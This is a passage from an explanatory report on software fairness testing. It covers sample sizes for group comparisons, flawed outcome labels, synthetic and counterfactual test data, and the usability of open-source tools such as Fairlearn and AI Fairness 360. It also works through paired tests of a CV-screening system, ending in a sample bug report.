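A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all samples would fall short. For 80% of samples to reach significance, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The tester therefore needs $0.10 = 2.8 \times SE$, which gives

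$n=\dfrac{2.8^2\times0.49}{0.10^2}\approx385$.

If one group forms 5% of applicants, a test set needs about 7,700 people to include 385 of them. But a set that large also contains 7,315 people from the other group, which pins down that group's approval rate very precisely, so the tester can manage with fewer. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that allows for unequal groups. If the smaller group has a share $s$ of the test set and an approval rate of 40%, the total is

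$N=\dfrac{2.8^2}{0.10^2}\left(\dfrac{0.25}{1-s}+\dfrac{0.24}{s}\right)$.

| Smaller group's share | Test set that includes 385 of them | Test set needed if the tester uses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 770 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 3,970 |
| 2.5% | 15,400 | 7,740 |
| 0.5% | 77,000 | 37,900 |

These figures are for detecting any gap at all. If the requirement tolerates a gap of five points, the tester has to show that the true ten-point gap exceeds five, and the number needed per group rises from 385 to about 1,540. Under the invented loan requirement in the previous section, the result was "too few data" if either group had fewer than 200 applicants. But even with exactly 200 in each, a test would detect a ten-point gap only about half the time.

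True positive rates need more data than approval rates, because they count only people who would repay. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this point about the smaller group in particular in *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits for medical models. If half of each group would repay, a tester who needs 385 good borrowers per group needs 770 applicants per group. In Singh and colleagues' own example of predicting incomes, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing approval rates.

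In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) use simulations to show how small samples can mislead. They trained models on two real US datasets, one about reoffending and one about public health insurance, measured the racial gaps on held-out data, and then repeated the measurement with worse data. In the reoffending case, the true gap was seven percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the wrong direction. Sampling alone would produce fewer reversals, but the simulations also varied the split between training and test data, which probably added to the spread.

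### Small and overlapping groups

Combining attributes shrinks groups quickly. If an ethnic minority makes up 5% of applicants, women from that minority make up about 2.5%. If a fifth of those women are over 60, the older women make up 0.5%, and by the table above, the lender would need nearly 38,000 decisions to test that group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average, even if the system were perfectly fair.

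Many teams flag any gap above a fixed size without testing whether it is statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared that practice with a significance test on two standard datasets, each split 20 times into training and test data. For one small group in the reoffending data, a ten-point threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while the significance test never did. For one large group in the income data, the threshold missed a small but statistically significant gap.

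They also calculated how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, as a hiring filter might, even a group in which everyone is rejected needs at least 35 people before the difference from the average is statistically significant.

A non-significant result for a small group doesn't mean the system treats that group fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved, along with their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The team can then collect more data or merge similar groups. It can also examine how the system decides, including which features it uses and how they relate to the sensitive attribute. One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees did this without any client data, by mapping possible routes to discrimination with the client's staff and subject experts. Testers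 who know the product well could help with this mapping.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

A lender's records don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In other systems, every record has an outcome, but the outcome measures the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues describe a case in American healthcare that Obermeyer and others reported in 2019. An algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care used their past medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had lower past costs than equally ill white patients, so they got lower scores. A tester who compared the predictions with recorded costs would have used the same faulty measure as the algorithm.

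Measuring instruments can cause the problem too. Roy and colleagues also cite a study of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. The oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen that a blood test detected three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that tests a warning system against oximeter readings will miss some of the patients the system fails.

A tester can ask who recorded the answers treated as correct, and what those answers measure, without understanding the model. Finding better answers is harder and may require new measurements.

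### Invented applicants

A paired test avoids most of these problems, because the tester can invent the applicants and doesn't need real people's ethnicity or repayment records. But changing only the sensitive attribute may produce an applicant who couldn't exist.

The income dataset that many studies use has a field for family relationship. If a tester changes "male" to "female" but leaves "husband" alone, the altered record describes a female husband. A model may respond oddly to that combination, and the test fails even though no real applicant would be treated that way. The test can also pass when it should fail, because a model that penalises wives may give the female husband the same decision as the man.

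*FairLay-ML* (2024) estimated the rates of both errors. The researchers judged by hand whether 100 randomly chosen generated test cases were natural, and reported a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%, which matches 10 of 49 cases and 14 of 51. With so few cases, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Tool builders know about the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that generated inputs may be unrealistic, such as a loan application from a 10-year-old. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that unrealistic pairs contribute to false positives, and suggests rules such as "nobody below a certain age is married". *Latent Imitator* (2023) tries to generate people who resemble those in the real data, and measures success partly by how close each one is to the nearest real person. Closeness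 to real data helps, but it doesn't guarantee that both people in a pair could exist.

Fairness-testing tools are usually judged by how many discriminatory cases they find, which may discourage realistic test cases. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) still states the goal as finding as many such cases as possible, and its datasets allow between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion distinct inputs. A tool can find thousands of failures among that many inputs without finding one that an engineer would fix.

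Testers could do much of the filtering themselves, since writing a rule that turns "husband" into "wife" takes product knowledge, not machine-learning expertise. But even if the invented pairs are realistic, a 3% failure rate among them doesn't mean the system mistreats 3% of customers, because the invented applicants don't occur in the same proportions as real ones.

### Synthetic test sets

Synthetic data is a more ambitious substitute. A program learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates artificial records with similar patterns. A company can share these artificial records with less risk to privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs on their two datasets and measured the racial gaps in 100 synthetic samples from each. Whenever the real data contained a gap, the synthetic data understated it. One program, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment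 no matter how large the real gap was.

They conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations. They created their most unequal cases by reassigning people's race, which may have made the patterns unusually hard to learn, but the unaltered data gave the same kind of error. They tested only four programs on two datasets, so a better generator might exist. Until somebody demonstrates one, a test on synthetic data that finds no bias is weak evidence of fairness. European companies could also cite these findings when they have to explain why synthetic data wouldn't work.

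Copying the records of a small group, a simple form of data augmentation, adds no information about that group. If a lender has 50 applicants from a group and includes each one eight times, the test set has 400 rows for the group but still describes 50 people. At an approval rate of 40%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, but a formula that treats each row as a separate person gives 2.4.

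Synthetic data is more useful for checking the fairness test itself. A tester can generate applicants with a known ten-point gap between groups and see whether the team's script reports it. Roy and colleagues used artificial patients in a similar way to check their tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they specified the wrong columns, it identified none of 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and it gave no warning.

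### Asking people, or someone who already knows

Asking customers for information about themselves has had mixed results. Interviewees told Andrus and colleagues that optional surveys by US financial firms got very low response rates, though the paper gives no figures. When a social media company asked its users whether they would share more about themselves to improve the diversity of search results, the consensus was no, and users wondered what the company would then stop showing them. Healthcare interviewees had more success, partly because treatment often requires the information.

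If 20% of applicants answer, a team needs nearly 20,000 applicants to get the 3,970 labelled records in the earlier table. Even then, the result is reliable only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Applicants who distrust the lender may be less likely to answer and more likely to have had a bad experience.

Partial group labels may be enough for some methods that try to make a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid group labels from such methods. Hiding the labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the whole audit with a different random seed changed it in 54%. However, Tomar kept the full labels for measuring fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that a tester can do without them.

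Alternatively, whoever holds the sensitive data can release only totals, such as how many good borrowers in each group the system approved. The holder can add random noise to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data, a technique known as differential privacy. A setting called $\epsilon$ controls the noise, which changes each total by about $1/\epsilon$ people on average. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 (an average error of about two people) was enough for reliable results with 1,000 records, and 0.05 (about 20 people) was enough with more than 5,000.

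In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only group totals to examine the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Testers without machine-learning expertise can turn such totals into rates with a spreadsheet. But totals limit them to the comparisons that the data holder anticipated. A tester who sees a gap between women and men can't check whether it persists among people with similar incomes unless the holder also broke the totals for women and men down by income.

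In the EU, a lender that relies on Article 4a can't pass its applicants' ethnicity to another party, which complicates the use of outside holders. It might instead send its decisions to a body that already has the ethnicity data and get totals back, but that body would need its own legal basis to match the records. A separate team inside the company, like the compliance teams at the American lenders, would avoid the transfer and could give testers the totals for each release.

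## Whether the available tools can be installed and used

A tester who has a clear requirement and suitable data still has to do the calculation. Researchers have published dozens of free tools for this, from programs that search for discriminatory decisions to libraries that compute fairness metrics. Most were hard to get running when somebody tried them, and the easiest one to install still requires users to write code.

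### An attempt to install 41 tools

In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) evaluated 41 open-source tools from the survey of 100 fairness-testing papers. A tool passed if the evaluator could install it and work out how to use it within two hours, consulting its research paper if the instructions fell short. The time limit imitates a tester who is looking for a tool to use at work and will soon move on. Two researchers separately evaluated all 41 tools, a third combined their findings, and the team settled disagreements in a meeting.

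Only five tools passed. The other 36 failed for reasons such as outdated programming languages, broken links, sparse instructions and package conflicts. A package conflict arises when a tool needs an old version of a software package and another program needs a newer one. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which tool failed for which reason, so it's unclear how many of the 36 a patient programmer could get working.

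| Tool | Purpose | How the user runs it | Instructions | Last update, as of 2024 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTDD | Finds and excludes features that make a model unfair | Typed commands | Thin, though the research paper helps | 2022 | One sensitive attribute at a time |
| Fairea | Compares methods of repairing models | Typed commands or a notebook | Good | 2021 | Data must be in a particular folder |
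| Scikit-fairness | Measures fairness and repairs models | The user's own program | Good, with a website | Regular updates | User writes the whole program |
| FairRepair | Repairs decision trees and random forests | Typed commands | Good | 2022 | Slow on large datasets |
| RULER | Trains fairer neural networks | Typed commands | Lists commands but explains little | 2022 | Slow |

All five tools required some knowledge of Python and machine learning. None had a graphical interface designed for testers, and none helped users design test cases or test the ordinary software around a model.

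Choosing a tool also meant choosing between flexibility and convenience. Scikit-fairness accepts many datasets, but its users have to write a program around it. The other four come with a ready-made program, but their creators built them mainly for research datasets such as Adult, which covers incomes, and COMPAS, which covers reoffending. A tester at a lender would have to write code to use Scikit-fairness and would probably have to alter somebody else's code to use any of the others.

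### How much the count of five means

Nguyen and colleagues describe all five tools as easy to install, but they selected only tools that met that condition. Their standard for "easy" was also fairly relaxed, since LTDD met it even though its code needed small corrections before it would run. A tester who can't read Python might have given up at that point.

Several of the five tools do something other than testing. FairRepair turns an unfair model into a fairer one, and Fairea compares methods for doing that. Nguyen and colleagues list RULER as a generator of test inputs, but in their findings they describe it as a way to train fairer networks. LTDD looks for causes of unfairness, but it needs the training data, which a tester may not have. Scikit-fairness is therefore the only one of the five that obviously suits a tester who has only a system's decisions and the applicants' groups. Themis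 and Aequitas, which automate paired tests and are closer to a tester's usual work, both failed.

Two of the paper's four authors did the evaluations, and no outside testers took part. The paper doesn't identify which two. One author had more than eight years' experience in software testing, another was a junior practitioner whose government job included quality work, and the others were a senior data scientist and a researcher who studies software professionals. Someone with a machine-learning background would probably get further in two hours than most testers, so five may be a generous count. But a company that had decided to test for fairness would be unlikely to give up after two hours, and its testers could ask a data scientist for help.

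The failure of IBM's AI Fairness 360 is puzzling. Of the 13 libraries that Das and colleagues studied, it had the most stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing website GitHub. The evaluators must have installed some version of it, because LTDD's installation includes it. Perhaps they couldn't work out how to use it in time, but the paper doesn't give a reason. The audit is good evidence that most published research tools are not ready for a tester to use, but weaker evidence about the few toolkits that companies might consider.

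### Which tools still have someone looking after them

The audit's best performer, Scikit-fairness, is almost certainly Fairlearn. A small project called scikit-fairness began in March 2020, but its developers decided to merge it with Fairlearn, according to the README in the *Scikit-Fairness* entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. The original project's code last changed in February 2021, so it can't be the tool that was still getting regular updates in 2024. The survey that supplied the list of 41 tools also gives Fairlearn's website as the link for scikit-fairness.

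Das and colleagues left scikit-fairness out of their study because, they wrote, it had been renamed Fairlearn. It is more accurate to say that it merged with Fairlearn, which is the older project. Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 and moved to independent governance in 2021, according to *Fairlearn* (2023), a paper about the library. A tester who searches for scikit-fairness, which did best in the audit, may therefore find an abandoned project. The name "Aequitas" is also ambiguous. In the audit it refers to a program that searches for discriminatory inputs, but Das and colleagues use it for an unrelated University of Chicago toolkit that audits a model's predictions.

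Fairlearn is still being developed. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an archive of Python packages, lists releases in October and December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. The June release was version 0.14.0, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0.

AI Fairness 360 has had much less recent development. Version 0.6.1 dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and was still the newest version in Anaconda's *aif360* listing in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms data from May 2025 showed 207 open issues (bug reports or requests that nobody had closed) and no code changes since December 2024. A tester who runs into a new conflict may wait a long time for a fix, though the toolkit may still work well for many users.

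The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn* show the kind of upkeep a fairness tool needs. Fairlearn relies on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and Fairlearn's developers had to fix it for scikit-learn 1.2 in 2023 and again for version 1.6 in 2024. In between, they updated it for a new version of NumPy, a numerical package. According to the audit, nobody had updated LTDD, Fairea, FairRepair or RULER since the research behind them ended. Researchers usually write such tools to support a paper and have little reason to maintain them after it is published.

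Active development also causes problems, because instructions go out of date. In May 2020 Fairlearn's developers renamed the function that computes a metric for each group. In November they replaced that approach with MetricFrame. In July 2021 they renamed one of MetricFrame's inputs, and the old name was due to stop working from version 0.10.0, released in December 2023. A tester who follows a tutorial from early 2020 will get errors from a current version, and may not realise that the tutorial is at fault. According to the package description in CERN's *Fairlearn* listing, even the project's own example notebooks may not match the installed version. The description also still labels the library "Alpha", an early stage of development, eight years after the first release. The label may be out of date, but it won't reassure a company choosing tools for a regulated product.

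### Running one metric in Fairlearn

The invented loan figures from earlier show what a toolkit needs from its user. The lender approved 330 of 600 men and 172 of 400 women, and the team wants the ratio of the two approval rates. The tester first installs Python and Fairlearn, then gets a file with one row per application. The file needs a column for the decision, with 1 for approved and 0 for rejected, and a column for the applicant's sex. A script like this does the rest:

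```python
import pandas as pd
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, selection_rate

loans = pd.read_csv("loans.csv")

result = MetricFrame(
    metrics=selection_rate,
    y_true=loans["approved"],
    y_pred=loans["approved"],
    sensitive_features=loans["sex"],
)

print(result.by_group)
print(result.ratio())
```

The first line of output that matters gives the approval rates, 0.55 for men and 0.43 for women. The last gives the ratio, 0.78.

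According to Fairlearn's documentation, MetricFrame needs four things:

- `metrics` is the statistic to compute. Here it is the selection rate, which for a lender is the approval rate.
- `y_true` is the correct answer for each person, such as whether they repaid. The approval rate doesn't depend on it, but MetricFrame requires it anyway, so the script passes the decisions a second time as a placeholder. For a true positive rate, the tester would need real repayment records.
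- `y_pred` is the system's decision for each person.
- `sensitive_features` is each person's group.

The names "y_true" and "y_pred" are meant for users who know how people evaluate machine-learning models. To a tester, they are roughly the expected result and the actual result, but the documentation calls them "ground-truth labels" and "predictions".

The output contains no pass or fail, so if the requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8, the tester has to add that comparison. The tolerance in the invented requirement also requires a 95% confidence interval. Fairlearn can estimate this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same records, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratio for each sample. The tester has to request this with two more settings, for the number of samples and the ends of the interval. The result should be close to the earlier interval of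 0.68 to 0.89.

Another optional setting, `control_features`, splits the comparison by an additional column. If the tester supplies the applicants' income bands, Fairlearn compares women and men within each band, and both ratios are exactly 1. Fairlearn cannot determine which comparison the team should use.

The documentation's example uses ten people. Four of five women and two of five men get the favourable outcome, so the ratio is 0.5. Assigning the six favourable outcomes at random would produce a gap at least that large about 52% of the time, even though the ratio looks alarming. The tool shows the confidence interval and the number of people in each group only if the user asks for them.

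AI Fairness 360 requires users to make more decisions before it computes anything. Das and colleagues reproduce code from a project on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police. Its author had to specify which columns held the outcome and ethnicity, which outcome value was favourable, and which ethnic group was "privileged". Users also have about 70 fairness metrics to choose from.

A spreadsheet formula calculates a single ratio as accurately as Fairlearn, with less trouble. The library is worth using when a team wants several metrics, confidence intervals or comparisons across many overlapping groups, or wants to repeat the check for every release.

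### What programmers do with the libraries

In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for code that uses these libraries. They found 1,885 projects that mentioned at least one of 13 Python fairness libraries, but many only mentioned a library in a comment or loaded it without using it. After removing these and other irrelevant projects, they had 204 left.

About 71% of the 204 projects were tutorials or experiments, in which people learned about a library or explored methods. The other 60 had a practical purpose, such as approving credit, predicting which patients would drop out of care, or monitoring a model.

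Of those 60 projects, ten used group fairness metrics. The other 50 used helper functions, such as a count of false positives, from which a programmer can build a fairness metric. Das and colleagues call these utility metrics. None of the 60 used the libraries' metrics for individual fairness or for subgroups, such as women from an ethnic minority.

Some of the 60 projects may not have measured fairness. One of the paper's examples of a utility metric is a function that converts a dataset of comments into another format, which Das and colleagues acknowledge has no bearing on fairness. The number of practical projects that measured fairness with these libraries could be between ten and 60. A low number would fit with Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, in which at most three of 26 practitioners used an explicit fairness metric.

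The search could also have missed a lot of fairness testing. It covered only ordinary Python files, not notebooks, where data scientists do much of their exploratory work. It covered only public code, and most lenders and employers keep theirs private. It also excluded practical projects with a single contributor. Since a paired test needs no special library, a team could run thousands of them without appearing in the data.

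Das and colleagues also studied the questions and complaints posted on the libraries' GitHub pages. They collected 4,212 discussions, made up of 989 issues and 3,223 comments. A program sorted the text into 33 clusters of words that tend to occur together. Two researchers then read the top ten words and ten random examples from each cluster, named the clusters and merged similar ones into ten topics.

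| Topic | Share of discussions |
|---|---|
| Using datasets | 33% |
| Asking for opinions | 20% |
| Feature engineering (choosing and preparing a model's inputs) | 12% |
| Troubleshooting | 1% |
| Measuring performance | 1% |

The paper's text gives no figure for installation, but its rankings imply a share between about 10% and 12%. Datasets cause the most discussion. In one example, someone asked how to handle a dataset that produced an error.

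These percentages do not rank users' difficulties, because the discussions include the libraries' developers as well as their users. Das and colleagues' examples of "asking for opinions" include whether Fairlearn's developers should change their development process and whether they should rely on an outside package or write their own code, neither of which would trouble a tester. The researchers also counted every comment separately, so one long argument between two developers counts as much as dozens of short questions from users. More than half of the discussions came from Fairlearn.

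Das and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a given context. They may well be right, but only about 2% of discussions fall under the topic on definitions of fairness, judging from the other topics' shares. Some questions about which metric to use were probably counted under "opinions" instead. People who are completely lost may also never post, and a tester who gives up during installation leaves no record on GitHub.

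When the study's researchers listed what each library could do, they could usually rely on its documentation. For the poorly documented libraries, they had to read research papers and, when necessary, source code, which a tester is unlikely to do.

### Graphical interfaces and other shortcuts

The obvious remedy is a tool with buttons and charts, such as the dashboard that came with Fairlearn 0.4.0 in December 2019. The developers removed it from the library in July 2021 and directed users to draw charts with code instead. They gave no reason in the release notes. FairVis, a visual tool for finding bias in overlapping groups, was among the 36 tools that failed Nguyen and colleagues' audit.

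Nguyen and colleagues examined open-source tools and Das and colleagues examined open-source Python packages, so neither study covers commercial products. Neither study had testers try a graphical tool and a code library on the same task, so neither measured how much a graphical interface helps.

The loan example suggests that replacing the script with a form would help with only part of the work. A good form could prompt the user to consider confidence intervals and group sizes, which the script lets a user ignore. The tester would still need the loan decisions and each applicant's sex, and somebody would still have to decide whether to compare people within income bands. A tool with a default threshold of 0.8 would produce a clear pass or fail, but the lender might then adopt a standard that nobody there had chosen.

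Step-by-step guides are an easier way to start using these tools. Tessl's *fairlearn-fairness* entry, from a repository of quality-assurance material, explains how to run a Fairlearn check. It advises against applying the 80% rule everywhere and recommends setting the limit for each use with a lawyer's help. It also warns that Fairlearn doesn't detect proxies for race, such as postal codes. A gap caused by postal codes would still appear in the approval rates, but Fairlearn wouldn't identify the cause. Testers need this sort of advice, and a library's reference pages tend to leave it out. The entry has no evidence on whether testers have used the guide successfully.

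An AI coding assistant could also write the loan script, and might fix many of the installation problems that stopped the evaluators in 2024. Nguyen and colleagues don't report using one, so repeating their two-hour trial with one might well produce more than five successes. The tester would still have to describe the right comparison and notice if the script made a different one.

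## What expertise fairness testing needs

Fairness testing may require less machine-learning expertise than the tools for it do. All five tools that passed the two-hour installation trial required some knowledge of machine learning and Python, which partly supports the common-sense explanation that testers play a small part in fairness testing because they lack the expertise. But in the invented lending example, the hardest question was whether a difference in income justified a difference in approvals, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help answer that.

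### Four kinds of knowledge

The argument lumps together four kinds of knowledge:

- Programming: writing scripts that prepare data, submit inputs and record outputs.
- Statistics: working out how many cases a test needs and whether chance could explain the result.
- Machine learning: training, evaluating and repairing models.
- Domain knowledge: understanding the business, the rules it works under and the people its decisions affect.

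Testers who have worked on a product for years usually know a lot about its users, and many can write scripts. The eight steps that Chen and colleagues describe draw on these kinds of knowledge in different proportions. For a black-box test of a system that screens job applicants, a rough breakdown looks like this:

| Step | Knowledge it mainly needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the fairness condition | Domain, some statistics | Deciding which differences between applicants matter for the job |
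| 2. Choose the oracle | Domain, some statistics | Deciding whether a three-point change in a score matters |
| 3. Obtain inputs | Domain, some statistics | Writing applications that real people could have sent, and enough of them |
| 4. Execute the tests | Basic programming | Submitting hundreds of applications with a script |
| 5. Judge adequacy | Domain and statistics | Listing the kinds of applicant that no test covers yet |
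| 6. Report the bug | Ordinary testing skills | Giving steps that reproduce the failure |
| 7. Repair and retest | Machine learning and programming for the repair, much less for the retest | Retraining the model without making it much less accurate |
| 8. Monitor after release | Statistics and programming | Telling a real change in selection rates from monthly variation |

Machine-learning expertise matters most for finding out why a test failed and repairing the model, and least for stating the fairness condition and designing the inputs. White-box testing is an exception, because testers need that expertise to generate inputs from the model's internals. Judging whether the tests are adequate is hard for everyone, because the field has no accepted measure of adequacy.

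### How people with machine-learning skills did

If fairness testing mainly required machine-learning expertise, people with that expertise should do it well. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 such people try. They worked in fields from legal software to oil and gas, and averaged five years of programming experience and three of machine learning. All had run into fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

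Each participant received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, including their grades and family background. The task was to build a model that predicted pupils' performance, so that teachers could decide who should get extra tutoring. Participants worked on this on their own for 30 to 60 minutes. They then had an hour-long interview in which they explained their choices, explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for about half an hour, and used one of the two to assess and improve their model, describing their thoughts as they went.

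Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive attribute. One said that "the first thing is, of course, check the sex". Seven of the nine then tried to make the model fair by simply removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether other features might carry the same information. (The participant numbers listed for the nine and the seven don't quite match, so either count could be off by one.)

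Seven participants had set up the task as regression, which predicts an amount, such as a pupil's final grade. Five of them switched to classification, which predicts a category, such as "needs tutoring", after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. One chose a type of model because Fairlearn's example used it. The switch to classification may be harmless if teachers only want to know whether a pupil needs tutoring. But if they have few tutoring places, they also need to know who needs one most, and the category doesn't distinguish a pupil with a predicted grade of 2 out of 20 from one with a 9. Only two of the 11 participants objected to letting a toolkit shape the problem.

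Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples. Programmers often learn a new library this way, but here they also copied the example's fairness metric. Only one participant tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would mean for the pupils.

Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and 21 finished, so each question had 21 to 56 answers. Of 39 respondents, 32 said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts. Of 27 respondents, 21 said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness problem, and 20 said they would involve experts in the business domain. Many of these practitioners evidently knew that their training left gaps.

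Lack of knowledge may not explain all the interview participants' mistakes. They had little time to learn two toolkits, although they said they faced similar pressure at work. In the survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. Most of the small interview group made a basic error despite several years of programming and machine-learning experience. The study included no testers, so it can't show that testers would have done better.

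More experience with machine learning seems to help with fairness testing. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners with 2 to 15 years' experience while they worked on predicting which patients would return to hospital. The more experienced practitioners thought of more possible harms and more ways to reduce them. Three who had never studied fairness and didn't know the term "equalized odds" still compared the model's results across groups of patients, while some less experienced practitioners with fairness training did not.

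Experience with fairness mattered too. Six of the ten participants who were new to the subject took the toolkits at face value, as did four of nine with some experience and two of 11 with a lot. They computed every available metric without considering what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory once certain, often arbitrary, numbers came out right. The more critical participants included a sociologist, an ethicist and an industrial designer who had moved into machine learning. The interviews covered too few people to separate the effects of different kinds of experience, but they suggest that machine-learning skill, though useful, is often not enough.

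### Why removing an attribute can leave the bias in place

Most of Deng and colleagues' participants were relying on fairness through unawareness, the idea that a system can't discriminate by sex if it never receives anyone's sex. Chen and colleagues even list it among the definitions of individual fairness. A small invented example shows how it can fail.

Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women applied for a job in the past. Ten of the men and 60 of the women had taken a career break. Recruiters ignored the breaks and shortlisted 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

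| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Had a career break | 10 | 60 |
| Recruiters shortlisted | 60 | 30 |
| Model would shortlist | 90 | 40 |

A data scientist deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the rest of the data. In that data, recruiters shortlisted 24 of the 70 applicants with a career break (6 men and 18 women), or 34%, and 66 of the 130 without one (54 men and 12 women), or 51%. The model therefore learns that applicants with a career break are less likely to be shortlisted, although the breaks played no part in any recruiter's decision. If it shortlists everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%, it picks all the applicants without a break, 90 men and 40 women.

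The ratio of selection rates is then 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the recruiters. Deleting the column helped a little, because a model that knew each applicant's sex would have shortlisted every man and no woman. But the career break has become a proxy for sex. Deleting that as well may not be enough, because in real applications a combination of schools, hobbies and job titles can reveal someone's sex even if no single field does.

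A company may have good legal reasons to keep applicants' sex out of the model. If it still keeps that information in the test data, a tester can compare the selection rates for men and women and see any gap without knowing how the model learned it.

### A paired test from scenario to bug report

Testers can use Themis, the 2017 tool that automated the paired test, without knowing how a system works internally. They need only a list of the input fields and their permitted values. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) tried it on 20 versions of eight decision systems, trained on public data about incomes and credit, in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*. Machine-learning researchers had designed 12 of the 20 to avoid discrimination. One of these, built to treat women and men alike, gave favourable predictions to nearly equal shares of each, about half a percentage point apart.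 Yet Themis found that changing only a person's sex changed the prediction in 11% of cases, and changing only their race did so in 38%. The group comparison had hidden the effect of sex because some of the changes favoured women and others favoured men.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought similar tests to software that processes language. Its tool, CheckList, prompts users to write several types of test for each of ten capabilities, including fairness. One type, the invariance test, works like a paired test and changes a detail such as a name. Users can turn one idea into hundreds of cases with templates and ready-made lists of names, nationalities and religions. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These practitioners were specialists in language software,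 so testers without that background might gain more or less.

A test that swaps names to check for ethnic bias needs a control, a second name from the same ethnic group. In one of their results, swapping names in messages to airlines changed the verdict of Google's sentiment service in 15% of cases, Amazon's in 9% and Microsoft's in 2%. The swaps included Sharon for Erin and Jon for Sean, which hardly suggest a different ethnic group. Without a control, a tester who swapped in names from another group and saw 15% of verdicts change might wrongly conclude that ethnicity was the cause.

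Suppose a tester wants to check a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and sends those with 70 or more to a recruiter. The requirement is that an applicant's apparent ethnicity must not affect the decision.

The tester begins with the kinds of applicant the company sees, and writes CVs for several jobs and levels of experience. This is equivalence partitioning, a standard technique in which testers divide inputs into classes that the software should handle alike and sample from each. The tester then uses another standard technique, boundary value analysis, which concentrates on inputs near a limit. A CV that scores 95 will probably pass under any name, so the tester keeps 200 CVs that score between 60 and 80. *GenFair* (2025) generates fairness tests for language models by combining both techniques with small changes to the text.

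Next, the tester needs a list of names common among white British women and another of names common among British Pakistani women. Colleagues or customers from both groups can say whether the names are realistic and whether any suggest a particular age or class. In a test copy of the system, the tester submits each CV three times, under three randomly chosen names, two from the first list and one from the second, and changes nothing else.

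Suppose that switching between two white British names changes the decision for six of the 200 CVs, while switching from a white British name to a Pakistani one changes it for 26. In 22 of those 26 cases, the applicant with the Pakistani name loses her place, and in the other four she gains one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.05% of the time. The tester can calculate this in a spreadsheet with `=2*BINOM.DIST(4,26,0.5,TRUE)`. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so the tester should also check that one or two unusual names don't account for most of the changes.

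The bug report could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | CV screen rejects some applicants when a Pakistani name replaces a white British one |
| Environment | Test server, screening model 4.2, default settings, warehouse supervisor vacancy |
| Requirement | Apparent ethnicity must not affect the decision |
| Steps to reproduce | Submit CV 117 as Emily Clarke, then as Aisha Khan, with no other change |
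| Expected result | Same decision |
| Actual result | Clarke scores 71 and passes; Khan scores 66 and fails |
| Extent | 26 of 200 decisions changed, 22 of them against the Pakistani name; 6 of 200 changed in the control |
| Still unknown | The cause, and how many real applicants it affects |

This test requires no machine-learning expertise. The tester deliberately chose borderline CVs, so the 13% rate of changed decisions doesn't apply to all applicants. The six changes in the control warrant a separate report, because a name shouldn't affect the score at all.

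A chatbot test is similar but needs more care, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. The control is to send an identical message twice. The oracle is easier to apply to something definite, such as whether the reply offers a refund, than to tone. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that each test case record the purpose of the message, the earlier conversation, the expected fairness threshold and the test environment. Testers already write down most of this for other software.

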